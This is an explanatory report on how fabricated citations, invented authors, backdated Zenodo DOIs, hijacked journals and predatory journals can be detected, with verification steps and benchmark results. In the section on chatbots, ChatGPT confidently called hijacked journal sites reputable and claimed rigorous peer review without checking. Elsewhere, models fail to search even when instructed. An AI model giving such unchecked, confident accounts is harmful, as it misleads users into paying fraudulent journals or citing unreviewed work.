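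*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with more steps. It extracts a reference from a PDF, looks for it among references it has already verified, and then searches the web. A model compares the pages it finds with the reference. If they don't match, the system tries Google Scholar and publishers' sites, and the model compares again. The system labels a reference fake if any main field differs by more than a set tolerance, so "fake" includes references to real papers that list a wrong author.

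Shi and colleagues compared it with general models and with GPTZero, a commercial detection service. One test set contained 3,586 real references and 2,500 that they had altered or invented. The other contained 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts.

| Checker | Constructed set: fakes caught | Constructed set: real ones wrongly flagged | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: real ones wrongly flagged |
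|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open model) | 44% | 11% | 18% | 11% |

On the constructed set, GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as CiteAudit and raised no false alarms. On the set of references from manuscripts, it wrongly flagged almost half of the genuine ones. Shi and colleagues describe the two sets as strongly consistent, but the false alarms of GPT-5.2, GPTZero and Claude contradict this. They compared the sets statistically only on the share of fakes that GPTZero caught.

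A program that approved every reference from the manuscripts would have been right 86% of the time. CiteAudit was the only checker to beat that, but a quarter of its flags on that set were wrong. Shi and colleagues designed both the checker and the test, so an independent comparison might be less favourable.

They suspect the general models did poorly because they don't reliably search even when told to, and because users can't see what evidence the models used. If so, a developer could fix much of the problem by having ordinary code run the search every time and show the result.

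### Keeping the model out of the copying

Preventing the errors when the assistant writes the reference is better still. Szeider built a tool that lets a model search DBLP but not write out the bibliographic data. The model reads a vague description, runs searches and picks a paper from the results. It passes on only the paper's DBLP key, a short code that identifies the record. The tool fetches the record from DBLP, saves it directly to a file and tells the model where the file is, so the model has no chance to "correct" an unfamiliar name.

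On the same 104 descriptions, this design produced a fully correct reference 82.7% of the time, against 28.2% for web search. Szeider also tested a version in which the model searched DBLP but typed out the reference itself. That version got 47.1% fully right. Searching a good database was enough to stop false details in this test, but the model still left something out in 36.5% of cases, often the DOI or page numbers. Copying the record directly stopped these omissions.

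The model still chose the wrong paper 15.7% of the time, about as often as with web search, because some descriptions fitted several papers. Asking the user which paper they meant would solve part of this. The test also favoured the tool, since Szeider had drawn all the papers from DBLP. A historian or a nurse would need a different database, and many books and reports aren't in any such database.

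### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. His examples were comments from the model left in the text and fabricated references. Authors may still use AI, but arXiv's code of conduct makes each of them fully responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it (announcement quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

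arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave more detail to the CERN Courier (2026). A detection program picks out suspect papers, and readers can report others. After the year is up, an author can ask for reinstatement. In some cases arXiv will first want work that has passed peer review, typically three papers, before it lifts all restrictions. Co-authors normally share the responsibility, but not if somebody added their names without their knowledge.

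According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to police it at scale. Earlier data support this concern. Zhao and colleagues found that references in 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators were 4.5 times as likely to be fabricated as those in accepted papers, but they estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references still got through. The moderators weren't auditing reference lists at the time, so a program that checks them might catch many more.

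The workload has grown since then. Avasthi (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier. In October it limited each person to two submissions a month. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

### Judging a paper that contains a fabricated reference

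Dietterich justified the ban by arguing that when authors clearly haven't checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is a reasonable basis for a penalty, but an assistant usually has to judge a particular claim, and most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references among many real ones.

The assistant should first rule out an innocent mistake. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite a well-known machine learning paper, AugMix, under the same wrong title. The error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts peer reviews. Some references to nonexistent papers also don't come from chatbots. A security paper from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, cites a paper called "Heimdallr" from a 2021 conference. Xu and colleagues read the conference's full proceedings and confirmed that the paper isn't there. Reading the proceedings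 is the most decisive check available, and an assistant can do the same with a journal's table of contents.

A confirmed fabrication counts against the whole paper. Suppose one paper in ten is poor enough that arXiv's moderators would reject it. If an assistant picks one reference at random and finds it is fabricated, the 4.5-fold difference in rates raises the chance that the paper is one of these to one in three. Many fabrications are far worse. Tay mentions a machine learning textbook that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references, and an assistant would do well to discard such a source.

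The location of the fabricated reference also matters. If the paper cites it for the claim the user asked about, the claim has lost its support and the assistant needs another source. If the claim is the paper's own measurement, a fabricated reference in the introduction suggests carelessness, but the measurement may still be sound.

Publication in a journal is little assurance that a paper's references are real. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The journals with the highest impact had markedly fewer fabricated references, but across the broad middle range a journal's impact made no clear difference. A reference list with no fabrications isn't strong evidence of quality either, because anyone with a good search tool can fill a worthless paper with real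 references.

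## Invented authors and journals with real DOIs on Zenodo

In March and April 2026, somebody uploaded more than 1,600 fake papers with working DOIs to Zenodo, a research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, and presented them as articles published years earlier in two journals. Brzozowski and Chung (*The Ghost Couple*, 2026) found them because language models tend to give the same few names when a user asks for a made-up expert.

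### The names that models favour

Brzozowski and Chung, of Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, wrote three sets of 30 prompts. One set asked for a single fictional expert, one for two people who work together, and one for three. They sent the prompts to nine versions of Anthropic's Claude, a range of OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only some of the GPT models got the prompts for two people, and none got the prompts for three. Brzozowski and Chung then counted the names in the answers.

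| Model | Favoured name when asked for one expert | Favoured pair when asked for two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Elena Vasquez, 66% | Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Elena Vasquez, 30% | Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Elena Vasquez, 6% | Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Elena Vasquez, 10% | Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, 3% |
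| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Aris Thorne, 93% | Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova, 37% |
| GPT (highest rate of any version) | Elara Voss, 23% | No regular partner |

With 30 prompts, one answer changes the result by more than three percentage points, so small differences between versions mean little. When asked for three people, Claude Opus 4 gave Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and an Amara (surnamed Okafor or Okonkwo) in 20% of answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 never gave all three.

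Brzozowski and Chung argue that models favour particular pairs as well as particular names. Claude Sonnet 4's answers to the pair prompts are weak evidence for this. Vasquez appeared in 60% of them and Chen in 30%, so the two names would have appeared together in 18% by chance, not far below the actual 23%. The combined answers from all nine Claude versions are stronger evidence. Chen appeared in 38 of those 270 answers, and Vasquez appeared with Chen in 26 of the 38, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

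Newer Claude versions gave her name much less often. Brzozowski and Chung take this as a sign that Anthropic suppressed it on purpose, but a change in the training data could have had the same effect.

### From names to web pages

People publish a lot of unedited text from models, so the names that models favour also appear on the web. Brzozowski and Chung searched Google for pairs of these names, sometimes adding a word such as "researcher" or "university". For Vasquez and Chen they collected 515 pages, 460 of which had both names in the title or description. The high share is weak evidence of how often the names appear together, because most of the searches included both.

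One website that teaches reasoning lists Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and Amara Okonkwo as its faculty. Their portraits evidently came from an image generator, since Vasquez's shows a feather quill floating above the desk. A Spanish-language site about volcanoes now introduces Vasquez and Chen as its volcanologists. That site existed before language models did, so checking the age of its domain would have made the page look more trustworthy.

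A therapy clinic in Toronto lists Vasquez, Okonkwo and a Sarah Chen among its staff. The page loads their portraits from Unsplash, a stock photo site, and Brzozowski and Chung traced the pictures to uploads from 2019. They call this proof of fabrication. It proves that the photos show other people, but a small clinic might use stock pictures as placeholders. A better test would be to look up the therapists in the searchable registers that Ontario's regulators publish, because the page gives them titles that only registered psychologists and social workers may use in the province.

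Invented experts also make claims that people act on. According to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, the company Research Gold sold entirely AI-generated work as human medical research. It named Elena Vasquez as its founder and lead methodologist, then removed her from its site after 404 Media reported on the company.

A page that contains a favoured name can still be partly real. Brzozowski and Chung found the same names in website templates, as placeholders for satisfied customers. A real business that forgets to replace them publishes invented testimonials for a real product.

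### The 1,655 records

Brzozowski and Chung also searched ResearchGate, a social network for researchers, and found 436 publication records with the favoured names. Two journal titles in their collection looked suspicious: *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They then searched Zenodo for these titles, without specifying any author, and got 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers that their authors had archived there under the publisher's DOI. The other 1,655 had DOIs from Zenodo itself and shared three features:

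- Crossref had no journal with exactly that title.
- The records gave publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but for 99% of them DataCite had registered the DOI in March or April 2026.
- None of them linked to a publisher's DOI for the same paper.

Zenodo received one or two such uploads a month through 2025. Brzozowski and Chung count 991 in March 2026 and 666 in April. Those counts add up to two more than the total they report, so at least one of the three figures is slightly wrong. The uploads still averaged about 27 a day over the two months, which suggests they were automated.

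Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, just ahead of Liam Chen, with 74. Brzozowski and Chung treat this as confirmation of their method because they hadn't searched Zenodo for her. But they had picked the two journals from a collection of papers by such authors, so her ranking is not very surprising. A search for her name alone would have missed 95% of the records, so the names were useful mainly for finding the journals.

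The paper describes both journals as nonexistent, which is misleading for one of them. Researcher.Life's *Check if your research matches the topics covered in Gongneng Cailiao* gives *Journal of Functional Materials* as the English title of *Gongneng Cailiao*, a genuine journal from a research institute in Chongqing. An assistant that checked only whether a journal of this name exists could therefore have correctly found that it does and still drawn the wrong conclusion. A missing Crossref entry wouldn't settle the matter either, because eleven other agencies register DOIs.

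### Checking one record

An assistant that comes across one of these papers could check it as follows:

1. Read the start of the DOI. Zenodo's own DOIs begin with 10.5281 and belong to DataCite. As Crossref (2025) explains, searching for one in Crossref finds nothing, even if the paper is genuine.
2. Fetch the DataCite record and compare its two dates. The depositor types in the publication date, while DataCite's server sets the time of registration.
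3. Look in the field for related identifiers, where a copy of a published article should link to the publisher's version.
4. Look up the journal's ISSN and compare the title, country and publisher with what the paper claims.
5. Find the journal's website through an independent listing, not through a link in the paper, and look for the article in the contents of the volume and issue it names.
6. Search Zenodo for other papers from the same journal and see when they arrived.

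A lookup can also fail for technical reasons. In *Zenodo performance* (2026), Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge warn that Zenodo may block programs that make many requests without identifying themselves. An assistant should record such an error as "unknown" rather than as a missing paper.

Legitimate journals can fail some of these tests. *Odonatologica* is a real journal that used Zenodo's DOIs until partway through volume 49, when it moved to Crossref's. Its earlier articles may have no other DOI to link to. If a journal like this uploaded its back volumes all at once, hundreds of papers would have registration dates years after publication. The dates, the missing links to other DOIs and the burst of uploads would all look suspicious. The ISSN record and the contents pages would show that the journal is legitimate, so an assistant should give those two the most weight.

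The mismatch between the dates is strong evidence of deliberate backdating when nobody can find the earlier publication, as with these records. Brzozowski and Chung call the mismatch proof, but it isn't enough alone, because researchers often archive a paper years after publishing it.

### A correct ISSN on the wrong website

Both journal titles also have working websites that publish PDFs. The one for *Journal of Functional Materials* claims the ISSN 1001-9731. The weighted sum of its first seven digits is:

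1×8 + 0×7 + 0×6 + 1×5 + 9×4 + 7×3 + 3×2 = 76

The next multiple of 11 is 77, so the check digit should be 1, and it is. A random number would pass about one time in eleven, but this one passes because it belongs to the journal *Gongneng Cailiao*.

An ISSN's check digit, like the one in an ORCID iD, can't show that the number was copied. Looking up the ISSN would lead to a Chinese journal, which should prompt questions about an English-language website. But the site uses the journal's real English title, so comparing titles might not reveal a problem. The assistant would have to find out who publishes the genuine journal and whether the website belongs to that publisher. If it doesn't, the site is a hijacked journal, a fraudulent website that uses a genuine journal's name and ISSN.

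### From dead DOIs to working ones

The two websites print DOIs on their papers that no agency has registered, so anyone who clicked on one would notice that it doesn't work. The Zenodo records use the same journal titles and the same pool of invented authors, but their DOIs work. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that somebody noticed the weakness and used Zenodo to fix it. They don't identify the uploader, so the websites' operators are only the most likely suspects. As 404 Media points out, anyone with a free account can create a DOI on Zenodo.

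Many other checks would be just as easy to beat once a forger had read about them. The forger could tell the model not to use the name Elena Vasquez, paste any publisher's DOI into the related identifiers field, and spread the uploads over a year.

Zenodo's *What can I do to avoid spam detection?* recommends signing up with a university email address and giving authors' ORCID iDs, links to related work and details of funding. Honest depositors need this advice because the filter sometimes blocks them by mistake, but a forger could use it too. Only the university address is hard for an outsider to get. The 1,655 records got through without any links to related work.

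Registration times are harder to fake, because a DOI registered in 2026 can't get a timestamp from 2021. A forger can still give the true date, which avoids the mismatch but makes the paper look new. A forger could also register papers now and wait five years to use them. Adding an article to a genuine journal's contents page is harder still, since it requires access to the journal's website. An assistant should therefore rely most on records that a forger can't edit.

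Some forgers use real names instead of invented ones. NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) describes a network of fake journals that published more than a hundred AI-generated papers, some under the names of real professors. Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, learned from a colleague that one of the papers listed him as its author. Google Scholar had already added it to his profile. An assistant that looked him up there would have found a real expert in the right field, with the fake paper listed among his work. A publication list that Dhar maintains himself would have been a safer source.

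Complaining about a false byline doesn't always get the paper taken down. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者* (2026), recounts a case from an investigation by Times Higher Education. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, found his name on a paper he hadn't written and complained to the company that had registered the journal's domain. The company told him the article was gone, but it was still online under someone else's name, and two days later the name changed again. If an assistant had saved the paper's details on the first day, its author would no longer have matched the page, so it helps to fetch the page again before citing it.

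### How far the records have spread

None of the 1,655 records was in Semantic Scholar in May 2026, and Brzozowski and Chung found no sign that genuine papers had cited them. But DataCite makes its records available to any index, so this could have changed since.

Other invented authors already appear in the big indexes. Semantic Scholar lists two papers by Elara Voss, one of which claims an affiliation with Germany's Max Planck research institutes. In *"Ghost authors" at Stockholm University in OpenAlex*, Schubert (2025) reports finding several strange articles by supposed Stockholm University staff while checking how well OpenAlex covered the university. Three of the names were those of well-known Swedish politicians with an extra surname added. Looking up the university would not have exposed these papers, because it is real, so the assistant would have needed its staff directory.

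Preprint servers have the same problem. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes 15 fake papers on SSRN, with invented authors at real universities. SSRN had removed 11 of them by the time of the article. The citation alert suggests that one possible motive for such papers is to raise the citation counts of the works they cite. Nobody has established the motive for the Zenodo uploads.

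### Zenodo's response

Zenodo screens uploads with an automated classifier and human moderators. *How does Zenodo deal with spam?* says that the moderators aren't subject experts and can't judge scientific quality. Zenodo can also stop search engines from indexing uploads by users it doesn't yet trust. This helps protect people who search the web, but not programs that get their records from DataCite.

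The uploads broke rules that Zenodo already had. The 1 May 2026 version of *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* bars fake journals and publishers who upload in bulk to avoid paying for DOIs. It mentions machine-generated text only briefly. By the end of May, Zenodo had added a policy on generative AI, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, which specifically rules out bulk submissions of AI-generated content. This was before Brzozowski and Chung published their paper in June. The large number of uploads that spring may have prompted the change, but Zenodo hasn't given a reason.

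Zenodo appears to have made no public statement about the 1,655 records. Its blog posts from August and September 2026 cover new features and slow service, which it blames partly on automated traffic. When Zenodo takes down a record, the record's DOI leads to a "tombstone" page. An assistant that reaches one should check who removed the record and why, because depositors can also withdraw their own work. OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025) explains that depositors have the most freedom to do so in the first 30 days.

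### How long a list of names stays useful

Some real people are named Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen, so Brzozowski and Chung looked for a person with the right name, in the right field, at the stated institution, and counted a case only if they found nobody. A checker that blacklisted the names would flag every paper that a real Dr Vasquez wrote. A favoured name is a good reason to run the other checks, and two on the same paper are a better reason, but neither justifies rejecting the paper.

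Any such list also goes out of date. Claude's earlier default name, Elena Rodriguez, still appeared in 16% of Claude Opus 4's answers, but none of the versions from late September 2025 onward gave it. Brzozowski and Chung tested models in March and May 2026, so their list doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

Brzozowski and Chung also suggest that the names can show which model wrote a text and roughly when, but their own data raise doubts about the timing. On ResearchGate, the surnames that Claude, Gemini and GPT favour all became more common in December 2025, although the companies released the models at different times. Pages with these surnames peaked at 62 in April 2026, while a comparison group of similar surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month. The real gap is probably smaller, because Brzozowski and Chung collected up to three pages of search results for each query about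 the favoured names and only one for each comparison query.

Identifying the model may also get harder. Brzozowski told 404 Media that text with these names is flooding the web, where every company collects training data. A future Gemini could pick up the name Elena Vasquez from pages Claude wrote.

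## Hijacked journals and the chatbots asked to recognise them

The website that uses the ISSN of *Gongneng Cailiao* may be a hijacked journal. Investigators have documented several hundred of these since about 2011. Nearly all of them pass an existence check, because the real journal exists and its ISSN is valid. Only checking whether the website belongs to that journal can expose the fraud.

Hijackers make money by inviting manuscripts, accepting them within days without review, and charging the authors a fee. Orduña-Malea (2025), in *Fake scientific journals are here to stay*, puts the usual fee at 500 to 2,000 euros or more, but some hijackers charge far less, so the amount is a poor clue. A fee is a better clue when the genuine journal doesn't charge authors.

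### Copying a website or taking over its address

*Journal hijacking*, by Anna Abalkina, who studies academic fraud at Freie Universität Berlin, describes two methods. In the first, the hijacker builds a second website for an existing journal. This works well when the journal appears only in print, because the fake is then the only website under the journal's name. It has also worked well with journals in local languages, especially Chinese. The genuine *Chinese Journal of Evidence-Based Medicine* has a ".com" address, and two fakes use the same name with ".net" and ".org".

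Hijackers usually avoid large publishers, but in 2024 one cloned 13 journals from Elsevier, Springer and others. The copies even had the same cookie pop-ups, according to Retraction Watch's *New hijacking scam targets Elsevier, Springer Nature and other major publishers* (2024). Only the address differed, with "sciencedirects" in place of Elsevier's "sciencedirect". Ordinary code that compares the two addresses exactly can catch an extra letter that a person can easily miss.

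But the code needs the journal's correct address for comparison. A clone of Springer's *Journal of Academic Ethics* had an address that resembled that of the journal portal run by CSIC, Spain's national research council. An assistant that checked only whether the address looked academic would have accepted it.

The second method is to register a genuine journal's domain after it lapses. The *Russian Law Journal* stopped publishing in 2021, its domain expired at the end of 2022, and by January 2023 an imitation was online at the same address. The Web of Science, a selective citation index, included 59 papers from 2022 and 2023 under the journal's name. Abalkina writes in *Three journals’ web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions* that all of them may have come from the hijackers. The index's public journal list still linked to the address, which was correct when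 it was added.

### One hijacking, from the copied archive to the second letter

Sune Dueholm Müller, editor of the *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems*, describes its hijacking in *My journal was hijacked* (2023). A scholarly association hosts the real journal in its online library. The hijackers copied the journal's entire archive to their own site and added fabricated articles to various issues. They also fabricated articles under the names of past contributors, so a search for those researchers could lead there. Google and Bing both showed the fake site among their top results.

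Scopus, Elsevier's database of abstracts and citations, did the most damage. Its entry for the journal linked to the fake site, and all the victims Müller identified had reached the site through that link. Many were looking for a journal in Scopus because their universities reward or require publishing in journals it lists.

The fraud came to light in February 2023 because a doctoral student had submitted her manuscript to both sites. Müller rejected it, the hijackers accepted it, and she wrote to ask him which letter was right. He told her not to pay. Other authors had already paid up to $375, and one doctoral student had to postpone her thesis defence because a central paper had not appeared in the genuine journal.

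Scopus took more than two months to remove the link. The scholarly association complained to the company that had registered the fake site's domain, but the domain moved to another registrar. The site was still running that November.

An assistant asked about the journal in January 2023 could have found the same address in Scopus and in two search engines, none of which had confirmed who ran the site. It would have done better to start from the association's website and follow the link to the journal.

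### From fake sites into databases

Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, identified at least 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus since 2013. Of these, 44 got unauthorised papers indexed and 34 got their own web address into the genuine journal's profile, including 11 that did both. According to Orduña-Malea, some fraudsters managed this by posing as the journal's editors in messages to database staff.

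Other databases then import the papers. Abalkina found that they had spread from Scopus to ORCID and the World Health Organization's database of COVID-19 research.

*How hijacked journals keep fooling one of the world's leading databases* (Abalkina, 2021) describes a fake version of the *Annals of the Romanian Society for Cell Biology*. By mid-May 2021, Scopus had indexed nearly 3,200 of its papers from that year, compared with fewer than 100 a year before. The fake site had published more than 5,000, which at about $200 each would have earned it roughly $1 million. Hijacked journals together accounted for 41.5% of the papers Scopus had indexed from Uzbekistan that year.

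### How investigators find the fakes

The first clue to the Romanian case was an article about the Soviet war against Nazi Germany in a cell biology journal. Off-topic papers are common in hijacked journals because the owners accept any paper whose authors will pay. But this clue is less useful in medicine. *Unveiling the Hidden Menace* analysed 3,384 papers from 21 hijacked medical journals and found that they mostly stayed within the original journal's field.

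Abalkina then looked up the domain and found that somebody had registered it anonymously in October 2020, although Scopus had covered the journal since 2009. The date is good evidence of hijacking, though not proof, since genuine journals sometimes move to new addresses. The anonymity means little, because domain lookups seldom name the owner. Dadkhah, Oermann and colleagues (2024) combined domain data with a list of known fakes to look for new ones.

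Another clue was that the ISSN register listed the Romanian journal as print only. For an online journal, an assistant can compare the suspect site's address with the one in the register, if the entry shows one. A mismatch is a reason to find out who publishes the journal now, but a match doesn't prove the site is genuine, because a hijacker may have taken over the journal's lapsed domain. The University of Turku's *The pitfalls of publishing* recommends a similar comparison with the links in JUFO, Finland's journal-ranking portal.

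Even an investigator can't always find out who owns a journal. iSchools' *Hijackers target Scopus* reports that Abalkina asked the publisher and editors of *Obstetrics & Gynaecology Forum* whether the journal had changed owners, and none replied. An assistant should then say that it could not confirm the website, rather than call it a fake.

A new fake journal site needs an archive to look established, and fraudsters who run several sites often reuse the same papers. *Detecting a network of hijacked journals by its archive* (Abalkina, 2021) uses this reuse to find other suspect sites. Abalkina took the titles, authors and affiliations of papers in known hijacked journals and had a program search Google for them. If the same paper appeared in the archive of a supposedly unrelated journal, Abalkina treated that journal as suspect and searched for the papers in its archive too.

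This method led to 62 fake websites for 57 genuine journals, most of them belonging to one network. Abalkina predicted two of the sites before they began operating. The method works less well when a hijacker doesn't recycle papers. The Romanian fake had no visible back issues, just a message telling readers to email for them, and the Scandinavian one had copied the genuine archive. A paper can also appear in two places for legitimate reasons, because authors often post copies in university archives.

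DOIs can also help identify a hijacked journal. Some hijackers print fake DOIs that begin with 12, 16 or 20, although every real DOI begins with 10. Others register real DOIs, so the assistant has to compare the publisher in Crossref's record with the genuine journal's publisher. If the hijacked site has copied the journal's archive, a genuine article there could pass every test, so the assistant should also check where the article's DOI leads. A genuine DOI normally opens the publisher's page, not the clone.

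### The Hijacked Journal Checker

Abalkina and Retraction Watch, a news site that covers research misconduct, started a free list of hijacked journals in May 2022 with just over 100 entries. The list had 380 in October 2025 and, according to Retraction Watch, more than 450 by late 2026. That fits Abalkina's estimate of 70 to 80 new cases a year.

Abalkina finds some of the sites herself, and readers report others through a form. According to Retraction Watch, she then checks the journal's title, ISSN, database entries, domain registration, editorial board and archive. Each confirmed site gets a row in Retraction Watch's *Hijacked Journal Checker* (2022), which lists its title, ISSN and address next to those of the original. The journal *Degrés* has three rows because three sites are listed for it. Abalkina told Retraction Watch that the *Seybold Journal* has the most, with five.

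An assistant should search the list by exact address, because a search by title or ISSN also matches the genuine journal. *Corrosion Management*, for example, belongs to a British institute whose address ends in ".org". One of the journal's two fakes uses the same address but with ".org.uk" at the end, which looks just as plausible. Many rows give no address for the genuine journal, often because it is a print journal with no website, so the assistant can't always use the list to find the right site.

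A site's absence from the list doesn't show that it is genuine, because new fakes aren't on the list at first. Hijackers tend to abandon an address after someone exposes it, but the list keeps dead sites because their entries can still explain a strange citation years later. *Hijacked medical journals and the risk to scholarly integrity* (Pallás, Dadkhah and Dávid, 2026) studied 380 listed sites and found that more than half were still active.

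### What chatbots made of the fakes

Dadkhah, Oermann and colleagues gave ChatGPT the addresses on the Checker's list and asked about each site's quality and authenticity (*Diagnosis Unreliability of ChatGPT for Journal Evaluation*, 2023). ChatGPT recommended about 30% of them as reputable. One was a fake that used the name of the Human Frontier Science Program, an international research funder. ChatGPT replied that the Program published the journal and that it had a "rigorous peer-review process". When the researchers asked directly whether the site was hijacked, ChatGPT answered that it had no evidence of this.

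ChatGPT seems to have described the organisation named in the address without checking whether that organisation ran the site. Of the four checks, it answered the existence check when the question called for the identity check.

Dadkhah and colleagues also built a chatbot that could draw on the list and on research about hijacking. It correctly answered the questions ChatGPT had got wrong. This is good evidence for giving an assistant access to the list, but it doesn't show that the chatbot could recognise a fake journal that wasn't on the list.

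*Benchmarking AI chatbots* (Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid, May 2025) describes a broader test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Qwen, Perplexity and Claude. The test used 21 hijacked medical journals that were already known, 10 that investigators had only just detected, and the genuine version of each. Three types of question asked the chatbots to give general information about hijacked journals, identify hijacked websites, and verify genuine ones.

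The chatbots could explain what a hijacked journal is, but they couldn't reliably recognise either the fakes or the genuine ones. Even Copilot, which did best, made mistakes.

Hegedűs and colleagues submitted the study in March 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models used in it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant with web search would fail in late 2026. As with bixonimania, a repeat of the study would need new cases, since the old fakes are now in the Checker. It would also need to record whether each assistant searched the web.

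### Why a chatbot might reject a genuine journal

The choice of journals probably explains some of the mistakes about genuine journals. Every genuine journal in the test had a fake twin, and warnings about the twin contain the genuine journal's title and usually its ISSN. A model that matches names but ignores web addresses will apply the warning to both. Müller's article, for example, repeatedly puts the name of the journal he edits next to the word "hijacked", so a careless reader could take it as a warning against that journal.

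Web addresses may add to the problem. The genuine Scandinavian journal's address contains only the association's name and the journal's initials, while the fake one included the word "scandinavian". The wording of the question could also matter, since asking whether a site is hijacked suggests that it might be. If these explanations are right, chatbots should make fewer mistakes about genuine journals that nobody has cloned. Adding some of those journals to the test would check this.

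### What a wrong answer costs

An author who follows a bad recommendation can lose the fee and sometimes the paper, because most journals refuse work that has already appeared elsewhere. This is a practical risk. Pallás and colleagues found that AI tools, email and search engines were among the main channels bringing visitors to hijacked journals. The abstract groups the three together, so AI tools may account for only a small part of the traffic.

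Readers can also find the papers without looking for a journal. Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid's *Hijacked medical journals rank first via search engine optimization* (2025) examined six hijacked medical journals and found their content among the top 20 results for certain medical search terms. An assistant that relies on a search engine could find an unreviewed paper this way and cite it as a journal article.

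The paper may still be right, because, as Orduña-Malea points out, some authors do sound research and send it to a fake site by mistake. But Abalkina cites a study that found plagiarism in 66% of a sample of papers from hijacked journals, and the Scandinavian case shows that the named author may not have written the paper. An assistant should treat such a paper as an unreviewed manuscript by an unconfirmed author and look for the same finding elsewhere.

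Wrongly rejecting a genuine journal also does harm. Hijackers favour small, specialised and local-language journals, which have few other ways to reach readers. An assistant that dismisses such a journal because somebody copied it adds to the damage the fraud has already done.

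## Telling questionable journals from sound ones

A predatory journal usually has its own title and website rather than ones stolen from another journal. It often has a genuine ISSN and working DOIs, and it publishes the papers it lists. It therefore passes both an existence check and an identity check. However, it charges authors and skips the quality checks it promises, above all peer review. In *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, Florath (2026) cites an estimate that the number of papers in such journals grew from about 53,000 in 2010 to about 420,000 in 2014.

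Outsiders can't watch peer review, so the most direct test is to submit a bad paper and see whether the journal accepts it. John Bohannon did this in 2013. Florath notes that he sent flawed papers to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read, and more than half accepted them. An assistant can't do this while a user waits for an answer, so it has to rely on lists that people have compiled or on outward signs such as citation patterns.

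### What "predatory" means

Jeffrey Beall, then a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, coined the term "predatory publisher" in the late 2000s. He kept a public list of suspect journals and publishers on his blog until it went offline in January 2017. Copies of Beall's List survive, including one run by an unidentified person who promises only to update links and add notes. Most of the list's judgments are therefore at least about ten years old, and some of the journals may have improved since.

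In 2019, 43 experts from ten countries met in Ottawa to agree on a definition of predatory journals, which *Unveiling the Predators* (Šamárek and Martinek, 2025) quotes. Under that definition, predatory journals put self-interest ahead of scholarship and are marked by misleading information, departures from good editorial practice, a lack of transparency and/or aggressive solicitation of authors. The definition doesn't mention fees or peer review. *Unveiling the Predators* also quotes a definition from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which requires both a profit motive and a disregard for quality. The Journalist's Resource quotes a third definition, from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of scientific academies. That one describes a spectrum from outright fraud to unethical practices at some established, reputable journals.

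These definitions would classify some journals differently. A volunteer-run journal that charges no fees and never names its editors lacks transparency, but it doesn't seek profit. The definitions are also all hard to program, since a database doesn't record whether a publisher acts in good faith.

Some researchers object to the word "predatory". Daniel Acuña, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, calls it "a little bit too strong" and prefers "questionable", according to Lius in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*. Jennifer Byrne, who studies research integrity at the University of Sydney, told Lius that treating authors as victims is patronising, because many of them know what kind of journal they are paying.

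The lists differ as much as the definitions. *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing* explains that Beall's List and DOAJ cover only open-access journals, while the lists sold by the company Cabells also cover subscription journals. Šamárek and Martinek report that 72 journals appear on both an approved list and a list of predatory journals. China's early-warning list seems to measure something different. *What makes a journal questionable?* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that many journals on it rank highly by impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles.

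### A classifier trained on DOAJ's decisions

Zhuang, Liang and Acuña tried to automate DOAJ's reviews in *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals* (2025). They trained a machine-learning model on 12,869 journals in the directory and 2,536 that DOAJ had removed for questionable practices. The model uses features that distinguish the two groups to estimate the probability that a new journal is questionable.

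"Questionable" here means that a journal resembles those DOAJ removed for reasons such as giving no information about their editorial board. This standard is clear, but it doesn't establish that a journal skips peer review. DOAJ also readmits some journals it has removed. When Florath checked 4,264 that had been withdrawn for not following best practice, 16% were back in the directory.

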